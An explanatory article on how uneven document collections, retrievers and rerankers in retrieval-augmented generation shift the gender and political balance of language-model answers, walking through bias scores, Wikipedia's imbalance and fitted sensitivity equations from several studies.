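# How skewed document collections shift which groups language models name and favour

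## What does it mean for retrieved documents to over-represent a group?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into a language model's prompt, and the model answers using both those documents and its training. Developers adopted the method mainly to reduce invented or outdated facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing Chat among the products that retrieve web pages in this way. The retrieved documents also bring a particular mix of people, places and viewpoints into the prompt. When most of the documents concern one group, the model can name or favour that group more often than it would without them.

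Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, illustrate the effect with a question about agriculture. The model has to choose who is relevant to the topic. Its options include Hana Meisel (a female agronomist who founded an agricultural school), Theodor Bergmann (a male agronomist) and "Both". Both people are relevant, and without retrieval the model answers "Both". When the retriever supplies two passages about Meisel and one about Bergmann, the model answers "Hana Meisel" instead. The scoring accepts either name or "Both" as correct, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

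The answer here moved towards the woman. Wu and colleagues treat women and non-Europeans as the "protected group", a term from discrimination law that in these studies means the group whose treatment the researchers are checking. The example shows that a skewed set of documents can favour that group. In a companion example the rival candidate is Thomas Giles, a male pastoralist. The model alone answers "Thomas Giles", and with retrieval it answers "Both", although the passages again run two to one in Meisel's favour. So a similar skew in the passages can unbalance one answer and correct an imbalance in another, depending on how the model answers without retrieval. These examples are only illustrations, but measured skews also run in both directions. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that favoured women on questions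 about human rights and men on questions about actors and filmmakers.

### From the collection to the answer

The collection, also called the corpus or knowledge base, is everything the system can search, such as an encyclopedia, a news archive or a company's files. Its builders also choose what counts as a document. Wu and colleagues, for example, used Wikipedia but kept only the first 100 words of each article, so nothing an article said about a person after that point could reach the model.

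A retriever then scores the documents against the question. Older retrievers match words. BM25, the standard formula, raises a document's score for each word it shares with the question, raises it more if the word is rare in the collection, and adjusts for the document's length. It will not connect a question about "farming" with a text that only uses the word "agronomist". Newer retrievers use an embedder, which turns the question and every document into vectors (long lists of numbers) and has learned from examples to place texts of similar meaning close together. They typically rank documents by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and reaches 1 when they point the same way. Embedders can be small. The main one in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) has 109 million parameters, while the largest language model attached to it has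 405 billion. Both BM25 and cosine similarity can return a list that over-represents a gender or region, even though neither formula contains a term for these.

Only the k best-scoring documents go forward, and k is usually small. Kim and colleagues passed on a single document; Wu and colleagues tried one, two and five; Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, used ten. Some systems add a reranker, a second scorer that reselects or reorders the first results. In the pipeline that Park and colleagues studied, the retriever fetches 30 documents and the reranker picks five of them. The selected documents form the context. The generator, which is the language model, receives the question and the context and writes the answer.

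The generator still has what it learned in training, but it has no access to the rest of the collection. If 30 documents were suitable and only five were retrieved, the other 25 have no influence on the answer. A balanced collection therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. The mix of the k retrieved documents matters, and Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) add in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that their order can matter too, since documents at different positions in the context may influence the answer to different degrees.

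Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the document mix using 200 questions unrelated to social groups, each with two correct answers. A typical question in their dataset asks about "Michael Jordan", who may be the basketball player or the professor. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. All the documents were accurate and relevant, and the model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned credit only if it gave both answers. With all the documents in one prompt, as in an ordinary RAG system, accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model favouring the better-documented answer and suppressing the other.

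*Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described a "majority rule", by which models of the Llama 2 and ChatGPT generation leaned towards whichever claim appeared more often in the evidence. The models also relied more on the documents when the subject was obscure and more on their own memory when it was well known. If that carries over, the mix of documents should matter most for people like Meisel and Bergmann, about whom a model has learned little.

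### The bias score

To say how lopsided a set of documents or answers is, several of these studies use the same simple measure. Kim and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on search rankings. Each item s gets two marks: g₁(s) is 1 if the item favours group 1 and 0 if not, and g₂(s) does the same for group 2. The bias score is the average difference over all n items:

b = (1/n) × Σ [g₁(s) − g₂(s)]

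The measure runs from −1 to 1. For gender, women are group 1 throughout, so +1 means all women and −1 means all men. For politics, Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both put conservative views at +1 and liberal views at −1. Park and colleagues instead subtract women from men, so their signs need to be reversed before any comparison.

If a retriever returns ten documents, two about women and eight about men, the score is b = (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. The score converts back to the share of documents about women as (1 + b)/2 = (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, or 20%.

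The conversion is exact only if every item favours one group or the other. An item that favours neither adds nothing to the sum but still counts in n, so the formula in effect splits it evenly between the groups. If one of twenty documents is about a woman, thirteen are about men and six are about crop rotation, the score is again (1 − 13)/20 = −0.6 and the formula again gives 20%, though only 5% of the documents are about women. Scores for answers have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system that refuses every question has a bias score of zero, and they ask readers to check how many questions it answered too.

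The score is useful because it applies at every stage of the pipeline. Researchers can compute it for the whole collection, the retrieved documents, and the model's answers with and without retrieval, then compare the four numbers on one scale. The score means little unless it covers many questions. With k = 1, a single question can only give −1, 0 or +1, and a list of five documents that each concern a man or a woman cannot be perfectly balanced.

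Averaging over many questions can also hide skew, because opposite skews cancel. Park and colleagues measured the gap between the two genders on nine topics. The average of the signed gaps was 0.0004, which is almost neutral. The average of their absolute values was 0.0175, which is still small but more than forty times as large.

The score also assumes two groups, as does much of the evidence on RAG and group balance. Kim and colleagues use two groups to simplify their analysis and expect their method to extend to more. Zhao and colleagues say that their male and female labels do not fully account for gender.

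### Frequency, content and quality

The bias score measures how often a group appears, but the word "bias" covers much more. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague, and that researchers used the word for behaviours that harm different people in different ways. For RAG systems, it helps to distinguish frequency, content and quality.

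The agriculture example is about frequency. Kim and colleagues built a set of questions around it, asking for instance who has written memorable novels or plays. Shakespeare is a good answer, but a system that always named a man could be right every time and still score −1. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) cites a scheme by the researcher Kate Crawford that classifies this problem as under-representation, which means limiting a group's visibility, and lists stereotyping separately.

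Content is what the documents or answers say about a group. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) grades retrieved sentences on a scale from +3, for a common stereotype stated as fact, to −3, for a counter-stereotype stated as fact. A positive grade does not indicate whether a sentence is about women or men. Five documents about women and five about men give a bias score of zero even if all five about women repeat the same stereotype.

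Quality is how good the answers are when the question concerns a particular group. Dehghan and McDonald give the example of a user who asks for an article on population trends in the rural counties of the Great Plains. Most demographic studies cover places with more people, so the system may retrieve too little about rural counties or may rely on studies of urban areas when it writes. Either would make the article worse. The groups in their own experiments are categories such as popular and unpopular topics, or older and newer articles, so the results apply to women or non-Europeans only by analogy.

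A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Kim and colleagues found that the six models they tested responded strongly to the gender of the people in the retrieved documents. They suggest that developers had trained the models against traditional gender bias, which concerns pronouns and occupations, but not against a gender lean in which public figures they name. This is conjecture, but a model trained that way could pass a test for stereotypes and still name mostly men.

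### Over-represented compared with what?

Over-representation is relative to a baseline, so a figure of 20% women does not by itself show that men are over-represented. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) make this argument about erasure, a related idea, in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*. On their definition, establishing that a text erases someone requires describing a better alternative text and settling what information the text was meant to reflect. For example, a meeting summary that leaves out one employee's contribution looks like erasure when compared with a summary that mentions everyone, but a summary that omits people's nationalities does not if the source documents never gave them.

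A group's share of the retrieved documents can be compared with an equal split, its share of the whole collection, its share of the documents relevant to the question, its share of the real population concerned, or the balance of the model's answers when it receives no documents. The choice of baseline can change which group counts as over-represented. If 20% of the retrieved documents are about women, men are over-represented relative to an equal split. If only 10% of the collection is about women, women are over-represented, at twice their share of the collection. If the question concerns a profession in which a fifth of the members are women, neither group is over-represented relative to the real population.

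None of these standards is neutral. If the collection sets the standard, a lopsided collection is correct by definition, and users may not accept that. Liu and colleagues mention a general question-answering system trained only on English text, whose users might still expect it to draw on what people have written in other languages. An equal split is wrong for many questions because the correct answer is uneven. A list of popes, for example, will be all men. Zhao and colleagues do aim for equal frequencies, because each of their questions offers one candidate from each group and both are equally plausible, but they say that this "is not a general requirement". The agriculture question has the same design, so a lean towards either candidate counts as a skew there.

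### Why political leaning appears in these tests

Several of the studies run a political test, often alongside a gender test. Political leaning is seldom a protected attribute in law. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists groups defined by age, race, religion, sex and disability, among others, as protected under US federal law, but not groups defined by political opinion.

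Politics is appealing mostly for practical reasons, since it supplies opposed sides, questions without an agreed answer, and plenty of text that is already labelled. Kim and colleagues took matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, for example on the minimum wage, and had the model choose between them. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, collected 1,907 sets of three news articles on the same issue, one each from a left, a centre and a right outlet. They kept a question only if each article could answer it alone, so a skewed answer could not result from one article lacking the necessary facts. Their material also shows how a skewed answer can pass fact-checking, since every sentence may be true while the choice of sentences favours one side.

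Politics also serves as a contrast to gender. Kim and colleagues call gender the clear-cut case and politics the nuanced one, and a pattern that appears in both is less likely to be a quirk of how models handle names. However, documents in the gender tests are about a woman or a man, while those in the political tests argue for a side or frame events in its favour. Passing on a party's argument may not be the same behaviour as naming a male novelist, so when the two tests disagree, it is hard to tell whether the group or the kind of document made the difference.

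## How does an uneven collection become an uneven set of retrieved documents?

Several of the gender tests use Wikipedia as their collection. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteer editors who write missing biographies of women, reported that 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies on English Wikipedia were of women on 20 June 2026. That share corresponds to a bias score of about −0.59.

Women's share of biographies is rising slowly. It was about 15% when WikiProject Women in Red began in July 2015, and it passed 20% only in December 2024. The project also published a count for 14 March 2026, which found 430,722 women among 2,119,863 biographies. Between the two 2026 counts, the edition gained about 16,000 biographies, roughly 29% of them about women. At that rate, the total number of biographies would have to more than double before women's share reached 25%. Searching another language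 edition would not help much. Koren (2025) writes in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* that seemingly every other edition is at least as lopsided.

The evidence on geography is thinner. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) lists an analysis of 237 articles about philosophers in nine language editions, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Western philosophers were overrepresented among those ranked highest by links between articles. The Reporter for Kids describes a review of 22,924 biographies that appeared on the English and Spanish front pages over ten years, which found disparities in ethnicity as well as gender. Both studies measure prominence, not the share of all articles about people or places outside Europe and North America.

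### Why the encyclopedia is uneven

Part of the imbalance comes from the sources, because Wikipedia's editors have to rely on what others have already published. Women face greater hurdles to appearing in the media, according to The Reporter for Kids, so editors have less to cite about them. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, reviewed by Bayer and Czarking0, gives this account weak support. Professors with more press articles were slightly more likely to have a page on the German edition, while the number of their publications or awards did not predict whether they had one.

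Editors also have to judge who is notable enough for an article. The physicist Donna Strickland had no English Wikipedia article until she won the Nobel Prize in 2018. An editor had rejected an earlier draft because its references did not show that she qualified. The two men who shared the prize already had articles. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi found that editors nominated women's pages for deletion more often than men's (reported in Fortune, 2021).

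The people making these judgements are mostly men. Koren puts women at roughly 10–15% of editors. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined the most active editors of selected articles between 2021 and early 2025. In 14.2% of 800 editor–article pairs, the editor publicly identified as female. In 67.9%, according to the available location data, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. These figures are rough because the sample deliberately included many controversial articles, and editors who kept their gender private could not be counted as women. They also do not show that a different set of editors would write about different people.

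Better evidence on that point comes from a 2026 study by David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar, summarised by Bayer and Czarking0, which compiled a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading US research universities. Until 2018 the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely to have one. Members of Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created from 2015 onwards, so a deliberate effort by a fairly small group seems to have changed the balance in this part of Wikipedia.

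Women's higher chance of having a page did not make this part of the collection even, however. If women are 25% more likely than men to have a page but men outnumber them 3,721 to 2,104, women still account for only about 41% of the pages. The overall share of women does not show whether a collection is uneven because editors treat similar people differently, because the profession itself is uneven, or both.

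The people who build a RAG system can change the balance again when they choose which articles to keep. If they load only the English edition, they leave out anyone whose page exists only in another language. People can also skew a collection on purpose.

### The occupation collection

In *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues give the clearest measurement of what a retriever does with an uneven collection. They started from Pantheon, a database of historical figures that tracks how much attention each person's biography receives across Wikipedia's language editions. They fetched the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article. They then dropped anyone whose gender label was missing or differed between Pantheon and Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia.

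They kept only occupations with at least five women and five men, so that they could fill a five-document context with either gender. They also removed sports, where they considered the gender distribution inherently skewed, and occupations with negative connotations, such as "extremist". This left 55 occupations and 73,817 people, of whom 18,774 (25.4%) were women, giving the collection a bias score of −0.491. The collection is somewhat more balanced than Wikipedia as a whole, perhaps partly because of these filters.

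Four templates, such as "Name a person known for working as a {occupation}", gave 220 questions for the 55 occupations. The retriever was GTE-base, the small embedder that Kim and colleagues also used, and it ranked documents by cosine similarity. The top document was about a man for 198 questions and a woman for 22. Women's share fell from about 25% of the collection to 10% of the top documents, and the bias score fell from −0.491 to −0.8. The answers also leaned towards men, by an amount that varied between models.

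Zhao and colleagues' paper on retrieval optimisation gives the same two scores, but it uses the same dataset and embedder, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### How much of the step is only averaging

The collection's score is an average over all biographies, while the retriever's score is an average over questions, with four for each occupation regardless of how many people belong to it. Politicians make up 26% of the collection but are the subject of only four of the 220 questions. Actors, politicians, singers and writers together account for 73% of the women's biographies but only 16 questions. Most of the remaining questions concern occupations in which women are scarcer, and in the median occupation women have 15% of the biographies.

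This matters because some increase in skew would appear even with a retriever that was indifferent to gender. Suppose that for each question the retriever considers only biographies from the right occupation, and that each of these has an equal chance of coming first. If an occupation has F women and M men, the chance that a woman comes first is F/(F + M). For philosophers (89 women and 1,143 men) it is 7%, and for models (293 women and 11 men) it is 96%. The expected share of women in first place is the average over the 55 occupations:

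(1/55) × Σ F/(F + M) = 0.224

That comes to about 49 of the 220 questions, or a bias score of −0.55. The formula already includes the extra chances at first place that men get from having more biographies, and those chances raise men's share of first places only in proportion to their numbers.

So the change in averaging accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.31 step, or roughly a fifth. The other 0.25 needs a different explanation.

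Luck is an unlikely explanation for finding 22 women in first place when about 49 would be expected. If the four questions about an occupation behaved like independent draws, the standard deviation would be about 5, putting the observed number about five standard deviations below 49. Under the most cautious assumption, that all four questions always returned the same person, the standard deviation would be about 11, and the observed number would still be about two and a half standard deviations below.

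| How the top document is chosen | Women first, of 220 questions | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Any biography in the collection, with equal chances | 56 | −0.49 |
| Any biography from the right occupation, with equal chances | 49 | −0.55 |
| Always the gender with more biographies in that occupation | 24 | −0.78 |
| GTE-base, as measured | 22 | −0.80 |

Women outnumber men in only six of the 55 occupations: actor, celebrity, companion, dancer, model and singer. A retriever that always returned someone of the majority gender in each occupation (third row of the table) would put a woman first in 24 questions, very close to GTE-base's result.

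### What could give men's biographies an advantage

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the larger number of men in the collection and to an embedder that appears to favour content about men. Given the arithmetic above, the embedder must account for most of the result, but several mechanisms could explain why it appears to favour that content.

A retriever can halve women's share of first places by scoring their biographies only slightly lower than men's on average. In an invented example, an occupation has 80 men and 20 women, whose similarity scores follow the same bell curve except that the men's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman only 58% of the time, but the chance that a woman has the highest score falls from 20% to about 10%. This is because the top result comes from the far end of the curve, where a slight shift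 in the average greatly changes the proportion of men and women.

The men's average might be higher because their biographies are more typical of the text an embedder learns from. In that text, a word like "philosopher" appears more often in passages about men than in passages about women, so the vector for a question about philosophers may end up nearer to men's biographies. The content of the biographies could have a similar effect. In the English edition, the opening overviews of women's biographies have tended to give more space to gender, family and relationships, which may leave less text to match a question about an occupation.

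Length is another possible cause, but it is unclear whether longer paragraphs are more or less likely to be retrieved. A longer paragraph gives the embedder more evidence about someone's work, but it can also dilute that evidence with other details. Men's biographies are also not always longer. In the census of biology professors, women's biographies tended to be longer than those of men with the same h-index, a measure of research output. That finding covers whole articles in one profession, while the occupation collection holds only first paragraphs, so it doesn't show how length affected retrieval here.

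The retriever may also have returned people from other occupations. It searched the whole collection, so a question about pilots could return an astronaut or a military officer, both occupations with proportionally far fewer women. At least one of the 55 occupation labels was also not neutral. "Nobleman" implies a man, although the dataset files 564 women under it. This affects only four questions, so it can't explain much of the gap.

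The totals show that averaging cannot fully explain the result and that luck is unlikely to, but they cannot separate the remaining causes because they do not show which 22 questions had a woman ranked first. If most of those questions were about models, singers and the other occupations where women are the majority, the retriever exaggerates whichever majority it finds. It would then favour women in a collection that was mostly about women. If the questions are scattered across occupations, and men come first even for singers, the retriever favours men whether or not they are the majority. Results by occupation would help to distinguish these two faults. A more direct test would be to change only the name and pronouns in a biography and check whether its similarity score changes.

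### Earlier evidence from search rankings

Researchers had studied this problem in search engines before RAG became common. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) compared BM25 with six neural rankers, learned models that score how well a passage fits a query. They used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million text passages with real queries from Bing. They had crowd workers label the queries whose results leaned furthest towards either gender, and kept 1,765 that did not refer to a gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

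The bias score was developed from their measure. In the simpler version of that measure, a passage gets a male mark if it contains any of 32 words such as "he" or "man", and a female mark if it contains any of 32 words such as "she" or "woman". Rank Bias is the average male mark minus the average female mark among the top t passages, averaged over all queries. A second measure, Average Rank Bias, averages the Rank Bias of the top one, the top two and so on up to t, so passages near the top count for more. In both measures, positive values indicate a male skew, which is the opposite of the sign convention used here.

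All the rankers leaned male. With the signs reversed to match the bias score, BM25 scored −0.039 on the top ten passages, and the two rankers built on the language model BERT scored −0.056 and −0.052. These scores are much closer to zero than −0.8, but passages with no gendered words, or with both male and female words, count as neutral in this test, whereas every document in the occupation collection is about a man or a woman.

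The comparison between rankers is more informative than the size of the scores. The neural rankers only reordered the documents BM25 had found, so the additional skew must have come from their scoring. It appeared in all but a handful of 96 comparisons across rankers, measures and list lengths. Rekabsaz and Schedl also trained four of the rankers with and without word vectors pretrained on other text. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the pretrained vectors increased the male lean or left it unchanged, which gives some support to the idea that an embedder carries over associations from its training.

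They acknowledge limits in their design. They did not measure the balance of MS MARCO itself, so BM25's skew could come from the collection, the scoring or both. Because of how they chose the queries, the scores do not represent ordinary searches. Better ranking did not always come with more skew. The larger BERT model found relevant passages slightly more often than the smaller one, and its results leaned slightly less towards men.

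Later research on these rankers tried to reduce the skew. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (2021) proposed a new measurement framework and a training method for BERT rankers. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) still uses the 1,765 queries and both 2020 measures, and finds that tighter control over gender slightly lowers ranking quality. Reusing the same test makes results comparable, but it also makes much of this evidence depend on one collection and one short list of words.

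### The same retriever with other collections

Testing the same retriever on different collections can help show whether the skew comes from the retriever. GTE-base allows a rough comparison. When Kim and colleagues used it to retrieve documents about public figures, its gender score was −0.52 on a collection they used for validation but −0.25 on Natural Questions, a collection built from Wikipedia. On the occupation collection, it scored −0.8.

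The embedder's bias depends on the collection it searches, but we cannot tell from the three numbers by how much, because the questions and the labelling also differed. Kim and colleagues had a language model judge which gender, if any, each document concerned. They say their measure cannot separate the embedder's bias from the collection's.

A balanced collection avoids part of this problem. For their political test, Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. GTE-base returned a liberal statement first for 112 of 200 questions and a conservative one for 88, a score of −0.12. The embedder may lean slightly liberal, but a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

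*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) found a much wider gap for gender. Its collection contained the first 100 words of 4,800 Wikipedia articles about prominent people in 48 fields, 2,400 about women and 2,400 about men. The questions asked for role models, influential contributors or recognised leaders in a field, and a small embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, retrieved five documents for each. Over 80 trials, women received an average of 12.5% of the exposure, which is their share of the retrieved list, weighted towards higher places. Although the collection was evenly split, the retrieved documents were about as male as those from the occupation collection.

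The result varied widely between trials. The average distance from an even split was 41.9 percentage points, more than the 37.5 points between 12.5% and 50%, so women must have had over half of the exposure in some trials. The collection was evenly split overall, but some fields may contain many more men than women. If the questions drew mainly on those fields, matching by topic could produce part of the gap even if the embedder did not favour men. Words such as "leaders" and "influential" may also be closer to the wording Wikipedia uses to introduce men. Whatever the cause, adding biographies of women until the totals match would not have been enough to balance the documents this retriever returned.

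## How closely do answers follow the group balance of the retrieved documents?

The retriever decides what the generator reads, but the generator can still follow those documents closely, loosely or hardly at all. Kim and colleagues describe this step with one equation:

answer bias = s × retrieved bias + model's own bias + error

Retrieved bias is the bias score of the documents placed in the prompt, averaged over all the test questions. The model's own bias is the score of its answers to the same questions without any documents. The sensitivity, s, is how much the answers' score changes when the documents' score changes by one. If s is 0.5 and the documents' score rises from −0.8 to 0, the answers' score should rise by 0.4. The error term covers everything else, such as the effect of documents too irrelevant or too poor for the model to use.

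### One document at a time

To test the equation for gender, Kim and colleagues used their open questions about public figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the questions, and the researchers removed by hand any without both male and female answers, keeping 145 for testing. The system retrieved one document for each question, and the model had to answer with one name. The political test had 200 questions built on the researchers' paired statements.

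They then retrained a small embedder many times to favour documents about women, or documents with conservative views, and kept 20 versions per task that covered the range of leanings. Each version retrieved documents for six models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion.

With no documents, all six models favoured men, with scores between −0.51 and −0.67. The documents the original embedder retrieved also leaned male, but less so, at −0.25. With those documents in the prompt, the answers scored between −0.51 and −0.66, so ordinary retrieval barely changed the gender balance. It changed the political balance much more for Mistral and the three Llama models, which scored between −0.81 and −0.89 without documents and about −0.5 with them. The documents scored −0.43. The Gemma models were close to the centre even without documents.

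These political scores expose a weakness in the equation. The documents leaned liberal and so did the models. If s is positive, adding the two terms should make the answers more liberal than the models alone, but they became less liberal. For the smallest Llama model, the error term has to be at least 0.35 to make up the difference, which is too large and too consistent across models to be noise. A document seems to displace part of the model's own leaning as well as adding its own. An equation in which the model follows the document for a share s of the questions and its own leaning for the rest would allow this:

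answer bias = s × retrieved bias + (1 − s) × model's own bias

Both versions give a straight line when only the documents change, but the line starts at a different point in each. The starting point therefore has to come from a fit to the data rather than from the model's score without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues found roughly straight lines for all six models. They report that every model was highly sensitive to the gender of the people in the documents and less sensitive to the documents' politics. Drawing a line in their published figures from the original embedder's result to the point where the fitted answers reach zero gives a rough estimate of s. For gender, the estimate is between about 0.8 and 1.1 for the three Llama models and the larger Gemma. For politics, it is about 0.5 for Mistral, 0.6 for the smallest Llama, 0.9 and 1.0 for the two larger Llamas, and only 0.1 for the larger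 Gemma. By this estimate, the gap between gender and politics is wide for some models and slight for the two larger Llamas. But the original embedder's result may lie some way off the fitted line, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

A sensitivity near 1 doesn't make the answers as balanced as the documents, because the model's own leaning remains. In the gender test, those four models' answers scored zero only when the retrieved documents scored between 0.32 and 0.38. If every document was about either a man or a woman, about two-thirds of them would be about women at those scores.

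The wording of the prompts does not explain the higher sensitivity for gender, since only the political prompt told the model to choose an answer "based on the CONTEXT". The gender prompt just placed the document above the question. The form of the task may matter more. A biography contains a name that answers the gender question, so the model can copy it. A political document argues about a topic, and the model still has to work out which of two other statements it supports. The political scores are also less certain, because the model that labelled the documents agreed with human annotators only 60% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 64% of the time.

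Kim and colleagues also found similar lines with a second embedder, other collections, and four more models. One of these models, Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters, leaned so strongly liberal and responded so little to the documents that no version of the embedder could bring the political score of its answers to zero. But a strong leaning did not always go with low sensitivity. Mistral's own political score was −0.81, yet it responded more to the documents than the Gemma models did.

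Heavily retraining an embedder to shift the gender or political leaning of the documents it returns may also make those documents less relevant to the question. The language model may then rely more on its memory, so the slope could mix the effect of the documents' leaning with the effect of their relevance.

### Setting the mix directly

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues avoided retraining by using a reranker to control which documents were chosen. They took paired liberal and conservative statements, turned 200 pairs into questions, and split the remaining statements into liberal and conservative collections. For each question, the retriever found the best match in each collection. The reranker then picked one of the two at random, with a fixed probability of taking the conservative one, so every document was the best match from its own side whatever the mix.

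If m is the probability of choosing a document from group 1, which scores +1, then 1 − m is the probability of choosing one from group 2, which scores −1. The expected score of the retrieved documents is:

m × (+1) + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1

An m of 0.5 gives an even mix, and an m of 0.1 gives a score of −0.8. In all four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B), the answers' score changed linearly with the documents' score.

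That result is less informative than it looks, because random selection of a single document produces a straight line whatever the model does. Suppose the answers score A when every question comes with a group 1 document, and B when every question comes with a group 2 document. If the reranker uses group 1 documents for a random fraction m of the questions, the expected score is mA + (1 − m)B. Writing E for the retrieved bias, 2m − 1, turns this into:

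expected answer bias = (A + B)/2 + E × (A − B)/2

If a model scores 0.6 with all group 1 documents and −0.9 with all group 2 documents, its sensitivity is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 and its line passes through −0.15 at E = 0. Any measured points will lie on that line apart from chance variation.

The useful result is therefore the slope. It is half the distance between the two extremes, so two runs, one with each group's documents, would be enough to estimate it. Kim and colleagues' lines are better evidence of linearity, since a retrained embedder doesn't switch documents at random. It probably switches the documents for the easiest questions first, and those answers could have been more or less responsive than the rest.

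### Several documents and their positions

Most systems give the model more than one document. In their later paper on retrieval optimisation, Zhao and colleagues extend the equation so that each place in the context has its own position weight:

answer bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + model's own bias + error

Here E₁ is the bias score of the documents in first position, averaged over all questions, and w₁ is how much the answers' score changes when E₁ changes by one. The terms for the other positions are defined the same way.

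The experiment again used separate collections for the two groups, but now each position had its own selection probability. To get a score of −0.6 in the first position, for example, the reranker took a group 1 document with probability m₁ = 0.2. Zhao and colleagues tried every combination of six scores with two documents (36 settings), four scores with three documents (64 settings), and three scores with five documents (243 settings). For each setting, they ran all the questions (200 for politics and 220 for gender) and recorded the answers' score. They used the same four models as in ReFaRAG.

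They fitted the weights by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors. To test the fit, they divided the settings into five parts and predicted each part using weights fitted on the other four. They then used these predictions to calculate R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

For politics, R² was between 0.899 and 0.987 across the four models and three context sizes, and the typical prediction missed by 0.03 to 0.08. For gender with two documents, R² was at least 0.987 for every model. With more documents, Llama's R² stayed at 0.973 or higher, but Gemma's fell to 0.398 with five documents, meaning the equation removed only about 40% of the squared error. Zhao and colleagues count the equation as predicting the answers in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, topic and context size.

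With several documents, a good fit does tell us something. For two positions, random selection guarantees only this more general form:

expected answer bias = c + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₁₂E₁E₂

The last term allows the effect of one document to depend on the other. The linear equation leaves it out, so a high R² means such interactions are small compared with the separate effects of each position. The test is still fairly easy, because the held-out settings lie on the same regular grid as the others and use the same questions. In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues applied the political weights to the question set from the earlier experiment and picked mixes that should have given a score of zero. The answers were always closer to balance than with ordinary retrieval, though their score was not always zero.

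The weights differed between models and between topics. On politics, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, Mistral on the first and last, and Qwen on all of them about equally. On gender, Llama again relied more on the early documents and Qwen on the later ones, while Gemma and Mistral weighted them more evenly. Individual weights shrank as the number of documents grew, as expected when more documents share the influence.

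A few weights in the five-document gender test were negative, meaning a woman's biography in that position slightly favoured the man. Zhao and colleagues suggest redundant or conflicting information as the cause. A weight whose true value is close to zero could also come out negative through estimation error, or because the linear equation describes that model poorly.

The design of the gender questions could explain why extra documents made the fit worse. Zhao and colleagues offered the model two names, the best-matching man and the best-matching woman for the question. If the reranker takes each group's biographies in order of relevance, only the first woman's biography in the context is about the female candidate, and any others describe women who aren't among the options. The answer may then depend on whether the candidate's biography appears at all. With five documents drawn at the same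 m, the probability that it appears is 1 − (1 − m)⁵, which is far from linear in m. The political documents don't have this problem, because several statements can support the same side.

An invented example shows how the weights work. Suppose a system retrieves two documents, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and the fitted own-bias term is −0.1. If men dominate both positions at −0.8, the predicted score is:

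0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−0.8) − 0.1 = −0.66

When both positions have an even mix, the answers score −0.1, so the documents must lean slightly towards women for the answers to balance. They balance when 0.5E₁ + 0.2E₂ = 0.1. If both positions have the same mix, each must score 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, which means a woman's biography appears there 57% of the time.

Changing only the first position also works. If the second stays at −0.8, the first needs a score of 0.52, which means a woman's biography appears there 76% of the time. Changing only the second position cannot work, because it would need a score of 2.5 and the maximum is 1. In general, the documents can offset the model's own bias only if the absolute value of that bias is no greater than the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the own-bias term here were −0.75, even a context made up entirely of women's biographies would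 leave a slight lean towards men.

### How much did ordinary retrieval skew the answers?

Zhao and colleagues also ran the 220 gender questions without controlling the mix of retrieved documents. Llama's score was −0.073 with no documents, −0.8 with one, and −0.664 with five. Retrieval seems to have turned an almost balanced model into one that named a man nine times out of ten when given one document.

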